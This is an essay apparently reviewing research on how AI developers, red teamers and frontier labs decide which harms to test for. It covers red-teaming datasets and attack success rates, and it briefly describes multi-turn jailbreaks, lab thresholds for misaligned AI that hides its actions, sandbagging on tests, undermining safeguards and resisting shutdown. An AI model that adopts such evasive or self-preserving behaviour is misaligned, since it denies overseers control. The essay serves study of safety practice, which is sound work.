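The chief operating officer of a healthcare diagnostics startup took this view. The officer thought the company's product didn't need to explain its results because it only supported a human's diagnosis. The officer also called the model's blind spots "low risk", since a bad outcome meant a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. Hopkins and Booth pointed out that the patient might disagree.

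Their main objection was that people tend to defer to a model's prediction, even when they would have done better on their own. A senior data scientist at a pet-care company shared this concern and was working with designers to make the model's uncertainty more obvious to users. Some companies had people review the predictions the model was least confident about. This is sensible, but it won't catch errors the model makes confidently.

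Users may also lack the information to catch a mistake. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why organisations that use AI in regulated industries may not know about risks their suppliers created: the supplier may keep the information to itself, the supplier may not know about the risk either, or the risk may arise only when several companies' components work together, so that it first appears in use. The paper would keep the user primarily responsible, but would give suppliers a share of the responsibility according to what they know and can prevent.

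Some of the IBM developers also relied on human checks, though often at a specific point. Seven had their agents ask users to approve, confirm or revise an action before taking it. One agent, for example, asked for confirmation before deleting a policy. This is easier to defend than hoping users will notice mistakes, because the user knows exactly what to check and when.

The developers disagreed about what should happen when the check fails. One described the agent as just a tool and said that if it worked badly, "the office worker is to blame". Another said nobody would want to fire an employee for an agent's mistake. A third had added a disclaimer that warned users of possible errors, but called it "a crappy solution".

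The questionnaire listed users trusting an agent too much or too little as one of its risks, but this risk appeared on only two of the 35 boards and came last on both. Users who trust an agent too much are unlikely to catch its errors. A team could check for this by planting mistakes in the agent's output and counting how many users notice, but a developer who assumes that users will notice has no reason to run that test.

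### The belief that it is another team's job

Developers may also expect a component's suppliers, or whoever uses it next, to deal with the harm. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always considered preventing it the job of someone outside their own team.

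Widder and Nafus connected developers' sense of responsibility with modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts that programmers can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it may also encourage engineers to think they are responsible only for their own part.

One engineer had used existing components to build public demonstrations and speed tests of machine translation. He said that his team was not fully responsible for the underlying framework, because it came from an open-source project. He thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed a translation service. He knew that translations could be biased, but he expected any engineer who picked up his work to know that too. People were more interested in the performance figures than in the meaning of the translations, and he didn't believe anyone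 would try to prove that his output was biased. Bias will go unchecked if the client assumes that the engineers have already tested for it.

Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 AI practitioners in Australia for *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*. The practitioners thought that lawmakers, employers and clients set the terms of their work, and that users and the machines shaped what happened afterwards. They accepted some responsibility themselves, mainly for technical decisions that only they understood.

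The weakness of that arrangement is that it makes the client responsible for problems that only the practitioner is in a position to notice. One practitioner said that "ultimately, it's up to the client", while another said that accountability never came up with clients because they didn't understand the algorithms well enough to ask.

Engineers who say that a harm is someone else's job may mean that they have no duty to prevent it, which is a value judgement, or that somebody else will prevent it, which is a folk theory and can turn out to be false. The translation engineer seems to have believed both. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of how product managers use generative AI, found that they too assumed others were taking care of responsible use, especially when their leaders did not emphasise shared responsibility.

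At IBM, 15 of the 35 developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to fall outside their role. One of them, the developer of the credit card agent, considered false answers intolerable. But the developer also said "I'm the tech guy," and that if the agent's behaviour wasn't reproducible despite the team's efforts, that was the organisation's responsibility. Developers can evidently give a risk high priority and still think somebody else should answer for it.

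There is a reasonable case for dividing the work this way. An engineer who writes a general method for training models can't foresee every use of it, and a bank knows its customers better than its software supplier does. But the division works only if somebody tests the whole system, and agents can make it hard to say who that should be. Another IBM developer, who worked on a system that combined agents from several teams, found it difficult to tell who was responsible when an action failed.

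Widder and Nafus found that engineers working within this division of labour did deal with narrow versions of bias and privacy. Scandals and new laws had made these problems well known, and a team could turn them into a self-contained task. Nearly half of the 27 engineers brought up privacy laws or similar rules. A researcher working for the military was concerned about mathematically measurable bias in weapons, but less concerned about bias in how customers chose their targets. An engineer can test for the first kind of bias in the lab, but testing for the second would mean examining the customer's decisions.

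Developers who wrongly believe that someone else is checking for a risk may not discover their mistake, because they may never hear about any failures that result. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, argues that poor record-keeping makes failures hard to trace to their source, so each company can plausibly blame another. A developer whose component contributed to a harm could go on believing that the component was harmless.

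Engineers sometimes look beyond their own component. One IBM team found a vulnerability in another team's tool, learned that fixing it was not a priority for that team, and looked for workarounds. Widder and Nafus interviewed an engineer whose client wanted what it called "object tracking" in a garment factory. She watched the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team let the project slide until the client gave up. Widder and Nafus suggest she may have been the only person on the team to watch the videos.

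## How do red teams and evaluators turn a belief about harm into a test?

Developers may leave a risk to red teamers or evaluators, who choose which harms to look for, write prompts, decide what counts as a failure, score the system's answers and report the results. Their most influential assumption is probably that harm comes from an attacker. Red teamers inherited this assumption from the armed forces and computer security.

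### An attacker, a target and a breach

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) trace the term "red team" to American war games in which some of a force's own members played the enemy and probed its defences. The team was called red because the presumed enemy during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted the term for teams that break into an organisation's systems to find weaknesses before criminals do.

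Both kinds of exercise have an attacker, a target to defend, and a breach, when the attacker gets through. When testers apply the idea to a chatbot, the attacker is a user who types a cunning prompt, the target is the model with its safety training, and the breach is an answer the model should have refused.

A breach happens at a particular moment, so testers can find it by reading one answer. But suppose a chatbot agrees every night for three months with a user's growing suspicion of his family. The user isn't attacking the chatbot, and perhaps no single reply is bad enough to count as a breach.

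Testers who talk about attacks don't necessarily believe that harm requires an attacker, though. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. In it, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found that people sometimes use "attack" and "adversarial" only for malicious behaviour, and sometimes for any stress test, including tests for bias or factual mistakes. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, defined AI red teaming just as broadly and included discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour. Testers' vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of a folk theory, and the contents of their tests are better evidence.

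Older kinds of red teaming are also broader than testing single prompts. According to Singh and colleagues, military and security red teams examine the people, routines and organisation around a system as well as the system itself. Testers with this background often complained that people who call prompting "red teaming" overlook what other fields have learned.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups and had them draw a machine-learning project and the places where an attack might come. Academic researchers in this field usually study attacks on an isolated model, such as tiny changes to an image that make the model misclassify it. The practitioners instead described whole workflows with several components. They also mixed attacks on models with ordinary security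 problems, and might mention fooling a model and cryptographic keys in the same sentence.

Bieringer and colleagues saw this mixing as confusion and judged that most of the practitioners didn't understand the threats well enough to secure their systems. But a tester who looks at the whole workflow is more likely to notice harm that arises outside the model. So testers may have taken the idea of an attacker from security, but their focus on one model and one output seems to come more from machine-learning research.

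### Choosing the harms

The most detailed study of how testers choose harms is *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* by Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026). They invited 76 people who had made or used public red-teaming datasets (collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke harmful answers) and interviewed 22 of them. Twelve had created their own datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. All 22 had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study is much better evidence about academic red teaming than about what companies do before a release.

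People who reused a dataset generally kept its categories of harm and rarely questioned them. Two of them took harmful instructions from AdvBench, a set of 500 adversarial prompts. Another used BeaverTails, which has 14 categories of harm, and found that most of its 100-plus harmful actions were rewordings of one another. Some had few datasets to choose from at the time. One chose a dataset that earlier papers had used so that the comparison with them would be fair.

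It is sensible for researchers to reuse a list of prompts, since they can't easily compare two methods that they tried on different prompts. But reuse also means that a belief about harm can keep shaping tests after the people who held it are no longer involved. A researcher who reuses a list for comparison may have no opinion about why its makers included weapons and left out loneliness.

Other choices did reflect the testers' own beliefs. One interviewee had picked mostly prompts that ask for illegal advice, "because I think this is most important and most straightforward", and considered fake news about celebrities less severe. The first reason is a belief about harm and the second is about convenience, but the interview doesn't show which mattered more.

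To make a dataset about social stigmas, another interviewee's team asked people about them and read papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. A third interviewee thought a dataset was representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy. That would be true only if the taxonomy was complete.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues concluded that these testers tended to overlook the setting in which people use a system, how a longer conversation develops, and who the user is. The testers usually had a generic population in mind rather than a specific group such as teenagers or older people. None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with anyone from outside computer science. Their field also rewards new techniques, and one interviewee disliked work that consisted of rewriting prompts because it contributed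 little technically.

Companies may have a different way of choosing which harms to test for. Gillespie and colleagues describe red teams that had to invent their own taxonomies while designers were still wondering which harms to look for. They compare this with the early days of social media, when platforms relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge content and often underestimated the harms to women and minorities. The comparison is plausible, but it comes from an essay by Microsoft researchers, not an empirical study of red teams.

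Sometimes testers have little choice in what they test, and the tests reflect the beliefs of whoever wrote their list of terms. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One was an outside expert testing a government chatbot, who received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Government agencies and firms that monitor the internet had compiled the list. At a social media company, each member of a team of four monitored a different set of keywords, and the team discussed only those keywords.

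### Putting a number on severity

A team that cannot test everything may rank hazards by multiplying likelihood by severity. Imagine a retailer that is about to release a support chatbot and has the budget for two tests. The chatbot is friendly, and in trials some customers kept chatting long after it had solved their problem. The team scores four hazards from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity.

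| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Data leak | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong refund advice | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Emotional dependence | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The team therefore tests for dangerous instructions and data leaks. Now suppose that one member persuades the others that dependence can cost people their sleep and their friendships, and they raise its severity from 1 to 4. Its score rises to 16, the highest of the four, and the data-leak test drops out. The chatbot and its users are exactly the same as before. (A severity of 3 would have been enough, since it gives a score of 12.)

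The original severity score also prevents evidence about frequency from changing the ranking. With a severity of 1, dependence can never score more than 5, even at the highest likelihood. It would stay in last place even if a survey found that most customers were becoming dependent. Such evidence could change the tests only after somebody had changed their mind about severity.

The new ranking isn't necessarily better. Customers whose addresses leak would have good reason to complain that the team dropped the wrong test. The arithmetic also treats a severity of 4 as exactly four times as bad as a severity of 1, when the team may only have meant to put the harms in order. And it assumes that the tests take the same amount of time. The team could probably check for leaks in a week, but studying dependence would require following customers for months, so the team might accept the score of 16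 and still decide that the test would take too long.

### Turning a belief into a rule

In the retailer's case, colleagues can argue about the number, but an assessment guide can set such a judgement in advance for everyone who uses it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is such a guide for developers and auditors. Most of its authors worked at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, and the original German text dates from July 2021, before ChatGPT.

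The catalogue divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each one, the developer or auditor rates how much damage the application could do as low, medium or high, though reliability can't be rated low. They don't have to examine a dimension any further if they rate it low, so a low rating can remove a whole group of tests.

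For safety and security, an application gets the high rating if a malfunction could injure people or cause very high financial damage. It gets the medium rating if it can't directly injure anyone but a malfunction could cause high financial damage, and the low rating if a malfunction could cause medium financial damage at worst.

These definitions assume that harm follows from a malfunction and that injury is direct. A companion chatbot that works as its designers intended but leaves a user isolated meets neither condition. It would probably get a low or medium rating on safety and security, depending on how much money is at stake.

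These tiers, which concern injury and money, apply to only one of the six dimensions that Poretschkin and colleagues assess. For fairness, an application rates high if it controls access to essential services or has wide-ranging effects on personal rights, such as one that decides on visas, loans or university places. Emotional dependence comes under autonomy and control, where an application rates high if it strongly influences what people perceive or do over long periods. The catalogue also warns that chatbots may lead people to give up much of their free time for "fictional interaction". This is a slow, non-physical harm to a willing user, and Poretschkin and colleagues recognised it well before most people had talked to a modern chatbot.

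In their catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues give a talking doll with facial expressions as an example of a medium rating for autonomy and control, which covers influence that is strong but temporary and carries acceptable risk. Someone who believes that children form lasting attachments to such dolls would rate it high. Poretschkin and colleagues also want developers to reduce the risk of emotional attachment by informing and educating users, which assumes that people who know about the risk can protect themselves. This assumption resembles the belief that a human will catch the error.

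The catalogue also treats people and companies somewhat differently. Its general definition of damage covers harm to people that the application directly causes, while its example of indirect damage is the money an organisation loses when its reputation suffers.

A critic can at least dispute the doll's rating, because it is in writing. Developers must also justify each of their own ratings in detail, and they remain responsible for risks that the catalogue does not list.

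### Writing the prompts

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people. Twenty of them treated red teaming as a search through a practically infinite number of possible prompts for the ones that make the model fail. A good search finds many failures, covers a wide area and avoids near-duplicates. The other two treated red teaming as detecting inappropriate content, an older task in language processing.

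Most of the 22 testers searched for single prompts, and only three worked with longer conversations. One studied how several innocent-looking turns can hide a request that the model would refuse if made openly. Another studied users who tricked a social chatbot into hate speech, and the third used one language model to make another contradict itself.

In all three, a person or program was still trying to make the model fail. Longer conversations alone therefore don't test how the model behaves with well-meaning users.

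A single prompt can also test for harm to a well-meaning user. One interviewee described asking a model whether prolonged phone use would affect the user's eyesight. In English, the model answered that it would inevitably ruin the user's vision and added sarcastically that going blind now would save trouble later. In Chinese, it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Both answers are bad, and anyone might ask this question. So tests can miss ordinary users, long conversations or both, and a team that fixes one gap may still have the other.

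The instructions testers receive can push them towards the attacker's role. Gillespie and colleagues mention an early project in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic told several hundred crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". A person with that instruction will presumably write like a troublemaker rather than a polite and anxious user. In an experiment by Feffer and colleagues, the wording of the instructions changed an automated red teamer's success rate, which suggests that the instruction to crowdworkers could affect the results.

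Ren and colleagues found that few red teamers in China drew on research about users. One company recruited users, but chose particularly aggressive ones and had them play the attackers. One red teamer tried to take the user's perspective when thinking up questions. When the researchers asked whom red teaming was meant to protect, red teamers gave vague and varied answers, including teenagers, people who believe others easily, and "only consumers" of the company's platform.

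One exception was a company testing a psychological therapy chatbot, which arranged for a counsellor to follow up with test users who showed signs of distress. The team regarded this as a duty because these users were helping it test the system. A team working on a therapy product is unlikely to overlook that its users might be vulnerable.

Beliefs about the developers can also narrow the prompts that testers try. One interviewee thought that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for flaws where its developers have already defended it. Another interviewee's manager told testers to use their imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any trick described online. This may often be true, but a team that skips published tricks for this reason won't find out when one still works.

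### Deciding what counts as a failure

Red teams usually measure the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If 40 of 500 prompts produce a harmful answer, the rate is 8%. The rate depends on what the testers mean by "harmful", even though it looks objective.

One person Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed said that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem". For example, a model asked for bomb-making instructions might make up some that would never work. A tester who thinks the harm lies in the model complying would count this as a failure, but one who thinks harm requires usable information would not. Given the same 500 answers, the two testers could report quite different failure rates.

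The testers had trouble with other cases too. Some models began by refusing and then gave the harmful answer. Two interviewees couldn't decide whether a model that reproduces the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song infringes copyright. One of them had removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, another widely used dataset, because he disagreed with their labels. A researcher working abroad was unsure about prompts on smoking cannabis because the law was different at home.

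These disagreements are all about individual answers. The chatbot that spends three months agreeing with a suspicious user would pass under every rule the testers considered, because the attack success rate is a proportion of attempts. For slow harm, it makes more sense to count people rather than attempts. A team might count how many of 200 users had less contact with their families after three months, and compare them with similar people who didn't use the chatbot.

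### Scoring the answers

Red teaming often produces far more model answers than anyone can read. One interviewee helped run a competition with more than two million interactions. Most testers therefore use programs to score the answers, either classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories) or general language models.

Each scoring program uses somebody's definition of harm. One interviewee said the team had inherited its definition of toxicity from the paper behind its classifier. Another used three scoring methods, hoping they would make up for one another's inconsistencies. The simplest looked for harmful words and produced many false positives and false negatives. The second was a published method that could score the same prompt differently each time, and the third was the interviewee's own. Using several methods can reduce random errors like these, but it doesn't help if they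 all use the same narrow definition of harm.

Eight of the 22 used some human review, and most of the testers considered people more trustworthy than programs. But most reported no criteria for choosing reviewers. One described the reviewers as well educated and good at English. Such reviewers may be good at spotting insults in grammatical English, but they may not be good at judging what would hurt a frightened 14-year-old.

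Evaluators who start from a different belief about harm can find that no ready-made scoring method suits them. The 12 practitioners interviewed for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* wanted to know whether their systems demeaned or stereotyped social groups, whether or not anyone was attacking the system. They knew of many published datasets, benchmarks and tools, but no more than two of them used the same one. Five couldn't use any public instrument because of doubts about how useful the instruments were.

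The practitioners often doubted that an instrument measured what its makers intended. One examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of the samples merely contained words about gender. Others found mislabelled examples. Half were uncomfortable with ever using public benchmarks, because developers may have trained a model on the benchmark's questions, which would make its score meaningless.

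All 12 had also rejected instruments that were too general. A stereotype that matters in one country or product may never come up in another, and a team that builds an office assistant needs examples from office work. Some also didn't know how to interpret the results. One said that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem.

Practical obstacles kept practitioners from using other instruments. Some couldn't send customers' data to an outside tool, and others lacked a suitable licence for a dataset. One organisation preferred a short list of test cases that must never fail, as in ordinary software testing, and it was unclear how to reduce a large benchmark to 30 such cases. Many teams ended up building their own tests.

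If the practitioners who measure stereotypes mostly avoid public instruments, the assumptions in those instruments may have less influence on which harms companies look for in their products than on academic papers. Lists of dangerous prompts may be different, since a request for bomb-making instructions needs less adapting to each product. The 12 interviewees are unlikely to be typical. The researchers emailed 73 potential participants they didn't know and interviewed only one, and people who had struggled with the instruments may have been more willing to talk.

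Five of the 12 said they often gave low priority to measuring a harm if they couldn't already see how to reduce it. At IBM, by contrast, some developers ranked a risk higher because its remedy was poorly understood. The two findings are compatible, since ranking a risk highly takes much less work than measuring it.

The belief that a harm is unlikely seems to have kept some tests from being run. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier account of the same interviews, reports that some practitioners had colleagues or clients who thought measuring openly demeaning text was not worthwhile because models with safety training were very unlikely to produce it. Even if they were right about open insults, a model can stereotype people without insulting anyone, for instance by calling a man a doctor and a woman a nurse in otherwise identical sentences.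 Skipping the measurement also means that nobody would find out if they had underestimated how often models demean people.

### Reporting the results

Testers who find a harm still have to persuade someone to act on it, and their position is often weak. Ren and colleagues found that red teaming usually came late. Eleven interviewees said it started after developers had built the software, and four said it came just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a delay. Some testers were also junior. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced a "blue team" of 17 senior engineers, whose job was to defend the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

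One red teamer recalled that by the fifth day of testing, his boss was hinting that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another tested weather-prediction software and found a way to pause its connected sensors. His team also generated false reports of weather disasters. Managers at first thought the reports might be entertaining enough to promote the product on social media, but then became furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

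The weather team's managers can hardly have believed that the danger was imaginary, since the testers had just demonstrated it. The cost of rebuilding the system explains their reaction much better than a narrow theory of harm does. The attacker-based view also worked well here, because the testers found a serious flaw by behaving like intruders.

Seventeen interviews, mostly with young men and partly arranged through personal contacts, can't show how common such pressure is. Five of the 17 were university researchers, who seem to have had more freedom. Two of them described reporting their findings directly to regulators. By contrast, an engineer at an e-commerce company said it put its shareholders first and aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, on the theory that regulators would go after only the worst offender.

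## Which theories of harm guide the testing of frontier models?

Managers find it harder to dismiss a tester's finding if the company has promised in advance to act on it. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, make such promises in published safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their frameworks on much the same theory of harm. They hold that a model can contribute to a catastrophe only if it has some dangerous capability, so the company should test for that capability before release.

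### From a capability to a test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the plainest version of such a theory. Staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and, for each, the smallest set of capabilities it would need to do so, which they call a critical capability level. "Early warning" evaluations measure how close a new model is to each level. If a model reaches one, the company can release it only after deciding that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. If it reaches none, the company treats its risk as acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to a severe harm.

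This argument is sensible if the capability is necessary for the harm. A model that can't help anyone with laboratory work won't help a novice grow a pathogen, even if its safeguards fail completely. OpenAI relied on the same reasoning. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that, until then, its models' limitations had given the company confidence that the models were safe to release, at least in the areas it tracked.

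The argument depends on testers finding out what the model can do at its best. OpenAI therefore runs these tests on a version that almost never refuses, gives it the best available supporting software, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Companies can still misjudge what a model can do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved in the breach because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated it.

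Testing for dangerous capabilities can also miss harms that don't require an unusual capability. A companion chatbot can keep a lonely user talking until midnight without any unusual ability, so a company could find no dangerous capability in it and still release something that hurts people.

The laboratories no longer consider capability alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some ability to act independently and hide what they are doing. A model could therefore cross the threshold in one workplace but not another.

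Anthropic has also changed how it argues for safety. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy originally set the safeguards required at each level of capability, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Since February 2026, the company has instead published reports that argue for its view of the overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case on misalignment into separate claims, including that "threat modeling is sufficient", so a reader can dispute the company's list of ways harm could occur.

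OpenAI is also reconsidering whether testing before release is early enough, since a capable model can do damage while its developers are still training or testing it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.

### Which risks the frameworks cover

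| Framework | Risks with thresholds | Risks under study |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI | Acting alone for long periods; underperforming on tests; self-replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological weapons |
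| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research and misalignment | Harmful manipulation (has an exploratory threshold) |

OpenAI's list is the oldest. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that the company needed an approach extending beyond its framework and would revise the framework. The company was still using the list in September, when *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

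The lists overlap a good deal, especially on weapons and on AI that speeds up AI research. This overlap is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be, because the companies read one another's work. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing risks and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

All three companies set a high bar for severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic counts threats to human existence and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems among catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "severe", and it also tracks some risks of "significant" harm below that level.

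OpenAI's definition covers casualties and economic losses, which are hard impacts in Swierstra's terms. A rigged election would count only if it also led to mass casualties or enormous economic losses.

### How persuasion left one framework and entered another

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk. The company removed it in the April 2025 revision, explaining that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria for severe harm and that many needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead rely on its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations (coordinated campaigns to sway opinion, often through fake accounts).

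OpenAI did not specify which of the five criteria persuasion failed to meet. The most likely seem to be severity and the requirement that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since propaganda usually works gradually and any deaths would come through the decisions of voters, crowds or soldiers.

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2026) later explained that AI was becoming part of everyday life, so the company needed to know that nobody could misuse it in this way.

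It also tested for the risk. The researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a group without AI, a group with a model that was explicitly steered, or a group with a model that was not. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and tried to elicit changes in behaviour. They studied the model's efficacy, or how well it changes people's minds, and its propensity, or how often it tries to manipulate them. A study like this can't reproduce an election campaign, but it shows that researchers can measure at least part of the risk before release.

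The two companies agree about much of the danger from manipulation. In its current framework, Google DeepMind describes this harm as slower than other severe harms and thinks society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI gave a similar reason for leaving persuasion out. Google DeepMind kept its threshold for manipulation and used these points only to argue against security measures that would slow innovation. Whether a company tests for a harm therefore depends on both its beliefs about how the harm works and its rule for which harms deserve a test.

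Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's documents through the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. Those rules may have helped make manipulation one of the framework's four categories of risk. The other three have tiers that describe increasingly dangerous models, but manipulation has none, and OpenAI still has no settled test for it. The company calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address these risks better than evaluations before release.

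None of the Anthropic thresholds in the table concerns persuasion either. The company handles influence operations through its rules for users. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathers these rules into a new section on deceptive campaigns, after the company caught state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using its Claude models to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

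OpenAI has a good case for monitoring these campaigns. A propagandist with a thousand fake accounts may need a model to write quickly more than to argue well, and a laboratory test of persuasiveness would miss that. But investigators who look for fake accounts are unlikely to notice a model gradually persuading an ordinary user in a private conversation. An evaluation with human participants could detect this, particularly if it lasted longer than one sitting.

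### Why a harmful answer does not measure uplift

Several of the thresholds depend on uplift, the extra harm a person can do with the model compared with existing tools. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares its models with tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI.

Getting a model to produce a harmful answer doesn't measure uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red teamers typically stop once the harmful text appears, without finding out whether anyone could act on it or whether a web search would have turned up the same thing. A shocking answer may be useless to an attacker, who might get a great deal of help from a model that never says anything shocking but explains why an experiment keeps failing.

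Asking experts to grade the answers doesn't solve this. Google once had specialists judge whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As Vaccaro and colleagues note, such graders assess the model from outside, and their grades don't show what a person could do with its help.

One proposed experiment compares people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people with ordinary tools. Suppose 10 of 100 novices complete a safe stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task using a search engine, and 30 of another 100 complete it with the model. The uplift ratio is 30/10, or 3. Comparing the second group's score with the model's score when it works alone shows whether the novices contributed anything or just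 passed on its work.

The ratio can mislead when success is rare. An increase from 1 to 5 successes in 1,000 attempts gives an uplift of 5. An increase from 400 to 800 gives an uplift of only 2, although it adds a hundred times as many successes.

If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model lets people do something they couldn't do before. But a small study could produce the same result by luck. If 2% of novices can do the task unaided, a comparison group of 30 has about a 55% chance of containing no successes (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). The proposal does call for much larger samples than those in most existing studies, large enough for at least a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift.

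Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so everything depends on how closely the safe task resembles the dangerous one.

The choice of baseline matters too. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, keeps the comparison stable. But when Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other companies' public models can do. If those models are as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Each release may add little, but the total could keep growing if several companies reason this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively. OpenAI tries to prevent this by promising that if a rival's release leads it to relax its requirements, it will still be more protective than that rival.

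Uplift in this sense also applies only to users who want to do harm, so it doesn't cover the lonely chatbot user. Google DeepMind's manipulation study uses a similar comparison but measures effects on the users themselves, and the same design could work for emotional dependence.

### Do experts see AI as a tool or as an agent?

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The groups disagreed about how important AI safety is, but 78% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

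Only 21% of the surveyed experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Field suggested that better explanations might help, but people who already think AI is just a tool have little reason to read about its possible motives. The survey can't show whether unfamiliarity with these ideas led to low concern or low concern led to unfamiliarity.

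The laboratories' frameworks use both pictures. Weapons and cyberattacks mostly fall under the tool picture, in which a malicious person misuses the model. Misalignment falls under the agent picture, in which the model itself does the damage. OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models. But neither picture obviously covers harm that arises from too close a rapport between a well-meaning user and an obedient model.

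Experts also worry about risks well beyond those that have thresholds. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 79% thought the same about the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

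This doesn't prove that the laboratories chose the wrong risks, since a researcher may be more concerned about false information because it is already common, yet think an engineered virus would be far worse. These surveys measured concern rather than opinions about which tests to run, so they can't show whether people who see AI as a tool design different evaluations from people who see it as an agent.

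### Which harms should testers look for first?

People who would test for catastrophic risks first argue that there may be no chance to learn from the first catastrophe. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and engineers changed the aircraft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that this process fails if the first accident is global or irreversible. OpenAI also notes that some safeguards must protect against harms that have never happened, so a company that waited for evidence from past use would act too late.

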